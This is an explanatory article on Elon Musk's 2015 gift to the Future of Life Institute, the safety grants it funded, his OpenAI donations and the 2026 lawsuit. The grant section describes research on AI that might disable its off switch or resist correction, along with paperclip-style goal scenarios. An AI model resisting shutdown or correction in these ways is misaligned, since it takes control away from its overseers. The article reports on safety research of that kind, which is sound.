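# Elon Musk's 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute and his later spending on AI safety and frontier AI

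## The January 2015 pledge and what Musk said about it

On 15 January 2015, Elon Musk, chief executive of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small American non-profit, for research on keeping artificial intelligence (AI) safe. FLI used the pledge to run the field's first open grants competition. That December, Musk helped found the AI laboratory OpenAI, and he later started his own AI company, xAI. Both build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models of their time. xAI has since spent far more than the amount of the 2015 gift.

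### FLI and AI safety in early 2015

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), started FLI in March 2014 with four co-founders, including Jaan Tallinn, who had helped found Skype. They wanted to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Volunteers ran the organisation. The Christian Science Monitor, in *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*, said its scientific advisory board supplied both "brain power and star power". The board included the physicist Stephen Hawking, the actor Morgan Freeman, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Musk himself, who was already advising FLI when he made his gift.

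"AI safety" was still a fairly loose term. It covered law and economics as well as engineering questions about how to make sure that a self-driving car or a trading program does what its makers intend. The part that drew the attention concerned superintelligence, AI that would far outdo people at nearly every mental task and the subject of Bostrom's 2014 book. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, an August 2015 review by the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrates the worry with a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which converts the Earth into paperclips. Nobody in the example intends harm, and the disaster comes from a very capable machine pursuing an innocuous goal without limit.

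Hardly anyone was paying for work on such questions. GiveWell put the budgets of two of the leading groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, at about $1 million a year each. Musk's pledge would have covered both budgets for roughly five years.

### Musk's warnings and investments in 2014

Musk had spent much of 2014 warning about AI, mostly with images from film and folklore. In August he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". According to Quartz's *Elon Musk is spending $10 million to save us*, he described a scenario like the paperclip story at a Vanity Fair conference, in which a robot told to get rid of spam decides that the best way is to get rid of humans.

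Musk's best-known warning about AI came on 24 October 2014, when he took questions at an MIT symposium. He guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning one that could wipe out humanity or ruin its prospects for good. "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," he said, comparing AI's developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. He also said he was "increasingly inclined" to favour regulatory oversight of AI, perhaps at the international level. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, England, which Musk also advised, quotes the remarks at length in *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*.

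Musk invested in AI as well as criticizing it. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'* listed Vicarious, a Californian AI company, among his holdings. TweakTown described him as an early investor in DeepMind, the London company that Google bought in 2014.

Musk gave his most specific warning in a comment that became public by accident. In November 2014 the website Edge published "The Myth of AI", a conversation built around the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thought fears of AI were misplaced. Musk's comment appeared below it and soon disappeared. According to SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI*, he had meant it to stay private. A forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserved the text. "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe," Musk wrote, and he gave ten years as the outer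 limit. He thought nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind could have any idea how fast the work was moving. He also acknowledged that the leading companies had taken "great steps" on safety. The ten years ended in November 2024, but "seriously dangerous" is vague enough that people could long dispute whether he was right.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

FLI held its first conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, with funding from Tallinn. The organisers excluded the press and invoked the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets participants repeat what they heard if they don't say who said it. FLI's version was stricter and required the speaker's permission to share any talk or statement.

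The conference's main achievement was its guest list. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists nearly 80 people in the caption to its group photograph. All three founders of DeepMind attended, along with Google's general counsel, two leading figures from Vicarious, and economists, lawyers and philosophers. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was there too. Other guests included Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, who had worried about superintelligence for much longer than most of the others, and Ilya Sutskever, who later co-founded OpenAI. Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) includes a biography of another attendee, Howie Lempel, who worked on catastrophic risks for the Open Philanthropy Project. That grant-making group, then linked to GiveWell, later added its own money to Musk's.

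Four long sessions dealt with AI's economic effects, the prospects for human-level AI, the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", and law and ethics. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI becomes able to improve AI, so that its abilities grow faster than anyone can manage. Musk spoke in the session on this topic on the afternoon of Sunday 4 January, alongside Bostrom, Tallinn and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. The programme listed the session as "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" and included the question of what people could do now to make a good outcome more likely.

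There is no public record of what Musk said there. Robert McMillan of Wired opened *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (2015) with Musk taking the stage, and thought it remarkable that someone so famous was addressing such a meeting, but he quoted Musk only from the pledge eleven days later. FLI posted slides from the other three speakers but none from Musk. Tallinn said more about his own talk, in which he had described a lunch where Demis Hassabis of DeepMind showed him a program that had taught itself the arcade game *Breakout* and played it ruthlessly well. Tallinn admired it, but also felt that he was watching "a toy model of how an AI disaster would begin".

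Tegmark had a practical aim for the meeting. In his later book *Life 3.0*, quoted in SuperSummary's study guide, he wrote that the organisers wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working", towards projects that researchers could start at once. The open letter that came out of the conference shows the same intention. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on FLI's website on 11 January. The letter is four mild paragraphs long, with no mention of extinction or a deadline. The signers wrote that AI research was making steady progress, that the possible benefits were huge, and that research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" was therefore "important and timely".

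A twelve-page list of research priorities accompanied the letter, and it is the better guide to what the signers wanted. As the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots explained in *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015), the drafters sorted the ways an AI system can fail under four headings:

- Verification: proving that a system meets its specification.
- Validity: making sure that a system which does meet its specification still has no unwanted effects. The paperclip machine fails here.
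- Security: keeping outsiders from tampering with the system.
- Control: keeping people able to step in once the system is running. The drafters put this as a question: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

They also included questions for other disciplines, such as who is liable when an autonomous vehicle crashes, how automation affects employment, and what "meaningful human control" of a weapon means.

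Many people could sign the letter because its wording was so moderate. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the initial signatories, including the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious and the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scholarly society. Musk and Hawking also signed, and a week later there were more than 4,000 names. Future of Life Institute's online copy of the letter (2015) now shows 11,251. That page is dated 28 October 2015, which is not when the letter first appeared. McMillan compared the meeting with the 1975 Asilomar conference, where molecular biologists agreed on safety standards for work with recombinant DNA, and judged that Asilomar had produced something much more concrete.

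### The pledge and the reasons Musk gave

The pledge came four days after the letter. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reprints FLI's announcement, which contains Musk's full written explanation. He noted that many leading researchers were calling AI safety important and wrote, "I agree with them", so he was "today committing" $10 million to research on keeping AI beneficial for humanity. This wording describes a promise of future money, although much of the press wrote as if he had already given it.

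FLI would run the programme. Most of the grants would go to AI researchers and the rest to related work in economics, law, ethics and policy, with some money for meetings. Anyone could apply, whether from a university, a company or elsewhere, through a website that would open the following week. Anthony Aguirre, another of FLI's founders, said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI from going full Skynet* that "relatively little funding" had so far been available for making sure AI turned out well.

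Musk joked on Twitter that he was funding research on AI safety because "It's all fun & games until someone loses an I", a pun on the "I" in "AI" and the "eye" in the proverb.

In a video that FLI released with the news, transcribed in part by Quartz, Musk said that some of the possible bad outcomes of AI were severe and that it was unclear whether civilisation could recover from them. With a risk of that kind, he said, "you should be proactive and not reactive". He also said AI could relieve people of "drudgery", though he conceded that this might put millions out of work. Hartford Business Journal's *Elon Musk gives $10M to fight killer robots* reports that he hoped for breakthroughs in areas of science beyond human intelligence. He thought his own gift was too small for the problem, and Business Insider (2015) quoted him as saying that "a much larger amount of money" should probably go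 to AI safety, in more than one way.

Musk gave two different reasons. In the written statement he deferred to experts, saying that leading researchers thought AI safety was important and that he agreed. But the letter those researchers had signed made a much weaker claim than Musk had been making since the summer. A person could sign it while thinking superintelligence was a century away, or impossible, and "I agree with them" blurred the difference. The reason he gave in the video is stronger because it doesn't depend on what any particular researcher believes. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail and then fixing it. If one failure could be final, they can't use that method, so the safety work has to come first.

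Musk's argument doesn't depend on a date either, and he gave none in the written statement or in the parts of the video that the press quoted. Two months earlier he had written of five years, ten at most. In the statement he also didn't mention the regulation he had leaned towards in October, or his investments in AI companies. He may have left these things out to be tactful, since many of the people whose authority he was relying on would have balked at a five-year forecast, and some of them worked for companies that would have been regulated.

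### How people received it

Headlines about the gift focused on robots. Hartford Business Journal described Musk as fighting "killer robots", The Christian Science Monitor as stopping a "robot uprising", and Jalopnik ran *Elon Musk Just Donated $10 Million To Keep Robots From Murdering You*. Campaigners against autonomous weapons welcomed the letter, which raised such weapons as a research question, but regretted that so few journalists had reviewed it seriously.

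Tegmark responded in July 2015, when FLI announced grants to 37 research teams. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* quotes him as saying that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI", not that it would come true. His complaint about the coverage was fair but awkward for FLI, since its own donor had invited the comparison. Musk had brought up *Terminator* in 2014 to point out that the people in the film had not expected that outcome either.

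Tom Dietterich, AAAI's president, said the gift would "jump-start research on AI safety". *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that Bill Gates called FLI's research programme "absolutely fantastic" in a conversation with Musk that spring. Gates also asked of people who dismissed concerns about AI, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

Many able people dismissed the worry about superintelligence. Andrew Ng, one of the world's best-known AI researchers and then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, called talk of it "a distraction" from serious issues in *AI Won't End the World, But It Might Take Your Job* (McMillan, 2015). He said that robot truck drivers taking people's jobs deserved more worry. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College, who had sat on the intelligence explosion panel in San Juan, also thought that more prosaic problems should take priority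 over the next few years. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, had called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex", and that another leading researcher worried about it no more than about "overpopulation on Mars". Lanier told the magazine that the argument was really about religion.

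Some of this criticism applies more to the headlines than to the programme. The research priorities included jobs, and Musk had talked about them in his video, so the grants could easily cover Ng's concern about truck drivers. The Mars remark is harder to answer because it is about whether to work on the problem decades early, even if the problem is real. Replies at the time mostly didn't address this. In November 2014, MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* suggested that some of the sceptics on Edge probably hadn't had time to read Bostrom's book. Future of Life Institute (2015) posted a talk abstract in June which acknowledged that some mainstream AI researchers dismissed the concerns, and said the talk would argue that the whole field needed "a fundamental reorientation".

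Musk's own argument is a partial answer to this point. If the first serious failure might be the last, and nobody knows when it could come, then waiting until the danger is close is a poor plan. But that only justifies spending money in 2015 if there was something useful to spend it on then, years before anyone had built the systems in question. The signers of the open letter believed there was, and closed it by saying that there were "concrete research directions that can be pursued today".

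## The research the gift paid for

FLI opened its grants competition on 22 January 2015, a week after Musk's pledge, and planned to start paying the winners on 1 September. Nearly 300 teams applied and 37 won. The Open Philanthropy Project, the round's only other funder, regarded these as the first grants explicitly meant to bring mainstream academics into AI safety research. It later wrote two candid reviews of the round.

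### From pledge to grants

The competition began with a public request for proposals. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) described two kinds of grant. Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, would support a small group for up to three years. Centre grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, would set up a research centre on AI policy. Whatever their subject, applicants had to aim to make AI "more robust and/or beneficial", not more capable. The institute wanted work that ordinary funders would probably turn down. It capped overhead, the share of a grant that a university keeps for running costs, at 15%.

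Applications went through two rounds. By 1 March each team sent in a summary of a few hundred words, a rough budget and a CV. Reviewers picked the most promising, and those teams had until 17 May to write a full proposal of up to 15 pages, or 20 for a centre. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence, and in late June a panel of scientists met to decide who would get what. FLI announced the winners on 1 July. Future of Life Institute's *Grants Timeline* (2015) then allowed two months for checks on the grants before any money went out.

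FLI sent its recommendations to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, and the fund made the grants. (A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose donor takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later.) FLI's lists of winners therefore give an "amount recommended" for each project, which may differ from the amount paid.

Musk had pledged $10 million, but FLI offered only about $6 million of it in this round and kept $4 million for later. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) explains that FLI had to distribute Musk's money at $2 million a year for three years.

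This made short projects awkward to fund. Suppose the panel filled the first year's $2 million, with $500,000 of it going to projects that lasted only one year. The remaining projects would need $1.5 million in each of the next two years, so $1 million of the $6 million would go unused. The panel would still have turned away good proposals because the first year was full. Two-year projects caused the same problem in the third year.

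Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000, which the panel could use for short projects without running into this problem. Its programme officer, Howie Lempel, also went through the budgets and asked some teams to spread one or two years' funding over a longer period, and many agreed. The restriction still made it harder for the winners to hire someone for three years, because the fund had to issue "three-year" grants as a series of one-year grants.

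Together the two sources came to $7.186 million, the "about $7 million" in FLI's announcement, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015).

Dario Amodei helped Lempel with the first-round applications and also joined the review panel. He was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy and now heads Anthropic, which competes with Musk's xAI. Eighteen months into the projects, Open Philanthropy's staff recalled in a follow-up review that he had argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those won grants. The staff thought, but weren't certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without him.

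### What the researchers did

About a fifth of the money, $1.5 million, went to a joint Oxford–Cambridge centre for research on AI policy, led by Nick Bostrom. This was the largest grant the rules allowed. In *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015), the University of Oxford said the grant would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute the world's largest institute working on the long-term prospect of smarter-than-human AI.

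*AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), a page that FLI has evidently updated since, lists among the centre's early work a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should be open about their work, a draft by Toby Ord on lessons from the atomic bomb, and "Safely Interruptible Agents", a technical paper on how people can interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. That last paper drew hundreds of press articles. The centre's main legacy was probably the Governance of AI Program, which grew out of it. Bostrom directed the program with the political scientist Allan Dafoe, and it studied subjects such as China's AI strategy and the relations between AI companies and governments. Three years in, one of its researchers, Jade Leung, still thought that the field had no policy recommendations solid enough to act on in the near term.

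Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley received $342,727 to study how a machine could learn what people value. Russell compares the problem to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In an existing method, inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches an expert and infers the goal that best explains the expert's behaviour. Russell's group turned this into a game played by a person and a robot. Both succeed only if the person gets what she wants, but at the start only she knows what that is.

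The resulting paper was "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016), which *AI Researcher Stuart Russell* (Kumar, 2016) lists among the grant's publications. The paper proves that the best way to play this game can differ from the expert performance that the older method assumes. For example, someone who likes both coffee and tea might make a cup of each so that the robot learns about both, although she would make only one if she were alone. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the robot can work out its best move from its current probabilities for the person's possible goals, without a full record of what has happened.

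Russell and his colleagues used a similar game to study the off switch. A capable machine might disable its own switch, since it can't achieve its goal once it is off. In their model, the robot can either go ahead with a plan or announce it first, which gives a person the chance to switch the robot off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 points to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Going ahead is then worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the robot announces the plan and she knows its real value, she will allow it if it's good and switch the robot off if it's bad. That is worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0), so the robot does better by leaving the switch working.

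This depends on the robot's uncertainty about its objective. A robot with a fixed objective gains nothing by asking, and the researchers found that it would disable the switch. The person also has to be a good enough judge of the plan, which may be difficult if the machine is much cleverer than she is. Kumar describes the off-switch paper but doesn't list it as a product of the grant.

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, the AAAI president who had welcomed Musk's gift in January, received $200,000 to work on what he called "unknown unknowns", things that a system's designers never anticipated. An image classifier trained on a thousand kinds of object will normally assign every image to one of them. In an early experiment, described in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016), his team tested standard classifiers on kinds of object absent from their training data. One test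 showed small pictures from the computer game *NetHack* to a neural network trained on a common set of photographs. The classifiers confidently sorted the new objects into the old categories. One type of classifier became more confident in its mistakes as its training data grew.

The team's remedy was to score each object for strangeness and raise an alarm when the score passed a threshold. A self-driving car, for example, might then slow down and pull over. The threshold is hard to set because nobody can collect examples of every strange thing in advance. Dietterich's team used a large unsorted sample from the real world, together with an estimate of how much of it was unfamiliar. They already knew how familiar objects scored, so they could subtract those scores from the sample as a whole to work out how unfamiliar objects scored, and set the threshold accordingly.

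They presented the method at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and proved that, with high probability, it will catch a chosen share of the unfamiliar objects, such as 99%. It was the first method with such a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the estimated share of unfamiliar objects isn't too low. It also doesn't limit false alarms, so a car that pulled over for every object would meet it too.

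Benja Fallenstein's project at MIRI was more abstract. The team followed the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the basic equation of rocket flight in 1903, long before anyone could build the rockets he had in mind. It wanted simple mathematical models of very capable machines, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. One was of a "corrigible" agent, which would have no incentive to resist its programmers' attempts to correct its goals. This is close to Russell's off-switch problem. The team also asked how to identify what a goal refers to when a machine describes the world in different terms from those its makers used to write the goal.

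Some of the grants had little to do with superintelligence. Oxford Martin School reported that Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control". Michael Webb, a doctoral student at Stanford, worked on how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial, a subject related to Andrew Ng's worry about truck drivers. The cheapest project described here was Katja Grace's AI Impacts, which tried to forecast when human-level AI might arrive. One of its studies compared the brain's computing power with that of supercomputers. Another looked for sudden jumps in the history of other technologies, to help judge whether AI might make one. Grace wrote in *New funding for AI Impacts* (2015) that FLI's $49,310, with $8,700 from Bostrom's institute, would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016 and leave a little for workshops and the website.

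### The second round and the rest of the pledge

FLI had said in 2015 that it would spend the remaining $4 million on whatever areas proved most promising. It chose artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do many different kinds of task, as people can, and in July 2018 it announced ten grants worth $2 million. The money came from Musk's original pledge, according to *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018).

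By then, according to the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), 181 teams were asking for $47 million in all, and FLI could provide about 4% of it. The largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Dafoe for the Governance of AI Program and to Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University for a mathematical study of how to control very general AI. FLI gave $224,747 to The Anh Han of Teesside University to study what would make AI developers keep to safety agreements while racing each other. Owain Evans of Oxford and Stefano Ermon of Stanford, who had won grants in 2015, won again.

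The two rounds account for at most $8 million of Musk's $10 million. Neither Conn's announcement nor the annual report mentions the other $2 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* page credits Musk with "seed funding" for the programme but gives no sum. (FLI also says there that it no longer accepts money from AI companies, including Musk's.) These accounts don't establish whether Musk paid the whole $10 million.

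The total for the first round is also a little uncertain. FLI's current page on the programme gives $6.5 million, but its July 2015 announcement gave about $7 million. The larger figure is what FLI planned to award, and the smaller one is probably what researchers received. In *And the winners are…* (2015), Max Tegmark described the winning teams as "recommended for funding" and wrote that FLI planned to award them about $7 million over three years. The grants still had to be checked, and later years' money depended on renewal, so some of it may never have been paid. FLI hasn't explained the change in any of these accounts. If researchers did receive $6.5 million, and if Open Philanthropy paid its share in full, Musk's part of the first round was about $5.3 million, and the two rounds used about $7.3 million of his pledge.

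A third figure, in the headline of the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, is presumably Musk's full $10 million plus Open Philanthropy's contribution.

### How much difference the money made

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the round overall. Its staff thought the proposals were strong and the panel chose well, and they were impressed that volunteers had organised the round in six months. But they thought the rush had caused some problems. Applicants were unsure what research was eligible, and some didn't know whether they should negotiate the 15% overhead cap with their universities.

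The pressure to keep budgets small was a more serious problem. FLI told finalists that a $250,000 project would have a much better chance than a $500,000 one, and a $100,000 project a better chance still. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget," it wrote. Making many small grants can make sense in a new field, where nobody knows which ideas will work. But a full proposal is a lot of work for a small grant, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of pulling out. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why the winners included rather little work on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. The gap was unlucky because companies went on to build frontier AI with deep learning.

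Apart from the centre and four grants for education and conferences, 32 projects shared a little over $5 million of the planned money, averaging about $160,000 each. Many ran for three years. In its later review, Open Philanthropy was surprised that the projects it looked at averaged around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

By that point FLI was reporting 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or joined. These counts don't measure how much of the work would have happened anyway, which Open Philanthropy's staff tried to judge. They picked out four projects as especially likely to help the field grow, and nine more that looked promising and probably wouldn't have happened without the competition. Eight other grants went to people or groups in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and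 the staff thought these recipients might well have done similar work anyway. They suspected the same of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy. They had also grown more worried about academics who describe their existing research as safety work to win a grant.

The staff had low confidence in these judgements because they had looked at the projects only briefly. They also weren't disinterested, since Daniel Dewey, one of the two main reviewers, had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and FLI's staff read both reviews before publication. Still, the reviews are critical of Open Philanthropy itself. Lempel thought its part in the round had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

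Some of the credit belongs to Open Philanthropy rather than Musk. About eight of the 37 projects fell below the funding cutoff until Open Philanthropy added money, and six of those eight went fairly well in their first year. The wider effects are harder to attribute. Russell later urged the National Science Foundation, a major American funder of basic research, to include language like FLI's in one of its own calls for proposals, and it did. One of its officials had contacted Russell partly because of the January open letter, which came before Musk's pledge.

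Russell had other funding. When Open Philanthropy considered paying for a new centre under him at Berkeley, it listed his existing support as about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. It gave the centre more than $5.5 million in 2016. Given his standing, Russell could probably have paid for "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" some other way, though perhaps not as soon. Grace had fewer alternatives. Her $49,310 grant was about a seventh the size of Russell's, and when it arrived she wrote that AI Impacts was "no longer in urgent need of support".

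## Musk's later giving: OpenAI and the Musk Foundation

In December 2015, eleven months after his pledge to FLI, Musk helped found OpenAI. He gave it $38 million over the next few years, nearly four times the pledge, and later sued it for becoming a business. The Musk Foundation has grown to about $16 billion, but its only known gift to an AI safety group is $4 million to FLI in 2021.

### What kind of gift OpenAI was

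OpenAI started as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk founded it with Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. Sutskever had attended the Puerto Rico conference, and Altman ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Because OpenAI had a safety mission but also set out to build frontier AI, Musk's gifts to it can count as spending on either.

The case for calling Musk's gifts to OpenAI safety money depends on why the founders wanted a new laboratory. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Altman's testimony that "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". Musk was particularly worried about Google, which had a large lead in AI at the time. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that OpenAI was meant "to serve as a counterweight to Google". To do that, OpenAI had to be roughly as good at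 AI as Google, so on this view building frontier AI was part of the safety plan.

The case against is that FLI's 2015 rules required applicants to work on making AI more robust or beneficial, not more capable, whereas OpenAI was free to spend Musk's money on both. A second strong laboratory also gives the first a reason to hurry. Musk recognised this danger by March 2023, when he replied "I agree!" to a tweet by Max Tegmark of FLI saying that "an unregulated race to the bottom" would end badly for humanity.

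It makes most sense to list Musk's OpenAI money separately. Dividing it between safety and frontier AI would require a record of what OpenAI spent on safety research in its first years, and even then the split would not account for the counterweight argument that the whole laboratory was a safety measure.

### How much Musk gave OpenAI

OpenAI's founders and other backers, including the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, jointly pledged $1 billion at the start. People have sometimes mistaken this for Musk's own pledge, but he also said that he himself would commit up to $1 billion. According to Techyes' *I did say that I would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026), he acknowledged this at the trial and said he gave less because he lost faith in OpenAI's mission. He added that he had also contributed his reputation and the company's name. When the judge told him to answer the question,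 he said, "In monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) describes him as visibly irritated by this questioning.

Musk had previously cited much higher figures. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had donated about $100 million, and a week later that he had donated "the first $100 million". That May he told the broadcaster CNBC that the amount was "on the order of $50 million". The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, compared these claims with an investigation by the technology site TechCrunch, which could trace only $15 million to him.

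The way Musk gives money probably explains much of the gap between $15 million and $38 million. In *All the causes Elon Musk's foundation has donated money to since 2002*, Coren (2020) reviewed nearly two decades of the Musk Foundation's tax filings and found three recipients that received far more than the rest. YC.org, a research group set up by Altman's Y Combinator, received $10 million. Two donor-advised funds, at the financial firms Vanguard and Fidelity, received $50 million between them. YC.org made grants to other charities, so it could have passed money to OpenAI, and so could the funds. A donor-advised fund can make a grant without naming the donor who recommended it, and American charities don't generally have to publish their donors' names. The filings can therefore show money leaving Musk's foundation and money arriving at OpenAI without showing whether the two are connected.

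InfluenceWatch reports that the foundation's 2016 return included a $37.8 million gift to Vanguard's fund. This is close to the $38 million from the trial, but that may be a coincidence, since the return doesn't show where Vanguard sent the money.

Other reports put Musk's total at $44 million and his last payments in 2020. OpenAI argued at trial that his direct donations stopped in 2017, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). If Musk kept supporting OpenAI indirectly, for example by covering some of its costs, that would explain both the later date and the larger total. The safest figure is $38 million, which both sides used in court.

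### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024, and later added Microsoft, an OpenAI investor, as a defendant. By then OpenAI had a very valuable for-profit arm, and Musk had started xAI to compete with it. The trial began in Oakland, California, in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Musk testified he had been "a fool" to put money into OpenAI.

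Musk's two main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He alleged that OpenAI had taken his money for a charitable purpose and then abandoned that purpose, and that Altman and Brockman had profited personally at the charity's expense. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also confronted Brockman with his journal, where he had written that pushing Musk aside and launching a for-profit would be "morally bankrupt".

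OpenAI's non-profit still owns about a quarter of the business. Molo repeatedly said "You can't steal a charity" and compared the arrangement to a museum whose gift shop takes over the building and sells the Picassos.

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and undo the for-profit structure. He also sought up to $150 billion in damages, which would go to charity rather than to him. One of his experts, C. Paul Wazzan, attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, about 3,500 times what he gave.

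OpenAI's first defense was that Musk had given the money without conditions. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), its lawyers asked every witness to describe specific restrictions on his donations, and none could. The witnesses included Musk's financial adviser Jared Birchall, his chief of staff Sam Teller and his adviser Shivon Zilis. This is good evidence that he never set terms for particular gifts, but it doesn't fully settle his claim, because the court also had to consider whether the founders' messages to one another had created a charitable trust. If Musk set no restrictions, he also didn't reserve any of the money for safety research, which matters for how to classify it.

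OpenAI also argued that Musk had no objection to a for-profit company as long as he controlled it. According to a timeline OpenAI published to support this, Musk created a for-profit in 2017 as a proposed new structure for the laboratory, and the other founders rejected his terms that September because he would have had sole control. In January 2018 he said that OpenAI would fail unless it merged into Tesla. He resigned as co-chair the next month, and in December he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, which capped investors' returns, in March 2019.

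The timeline is one party's selection of events, but Musk's own testimony, as Daily Journal summarises it, supports OpenAI on this point. He told the jury he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and wouldn't give him a fair share of it. Someone who thought a for-profit betrayed the charity would have little reason to want shares in it.

The jury did not have to weigh any of this. A claim for breach of charitable trust has a three-year time limit. Musk sued in August 2024, so he needed a breach that happened or came to light after August 2021. He said the breach was complete, or at least that he knew of it, only in 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the cap on profits. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit openly in 2019.

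On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. This was the first question on the verdict form, and they did not answer the others. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Molo called the ruling "technical", while OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it "substantive". Molo is more accurate about the charity, since neither the jury nor the judge decided whether a trust existed or whether OpenAI had broken one. Savitt has a point about credibility, because the jurors heard Musk's account of when the breach happened and rejected it.

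Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a post quoted by The Decoder (2026), he wrote that there was no doubt Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity, and that "The only question is WHEN they did it!" Timing was the only question the jury had answered. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a matter of fact. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

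### The Musk Foundation

Musk and his brother Kimbal started the Musk Foundation in 2002. It gave away an average of $493,801 a year up to 2015, when its assets fell to $57,000. Musk then began to donate Tesla shares, including $5.7 billion worth in late 2021. Tronco (2026), in *Elon Musk's $16 billion foundation gave away $400 million in 2025*, reports that the foundation is now one of the world's largest private foundations. It has three directors and almost no staff, and Musk spends about an hour a week working for it.

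The foundation gave away a record $474 million in 2024 and nearly $400 million in 2025. These amounts are close to the legal minimum, which the foundation has mostly been paying a year late. A private foundation must pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, but it can make up a shortfall the year after. The Musk Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for 2023 shows that it still owed $234 million from the year before and paid out $237 million. That left $422 million to pay in 2024. At the end of 2024 it owed another $394 million, close to what it gave in 2025.

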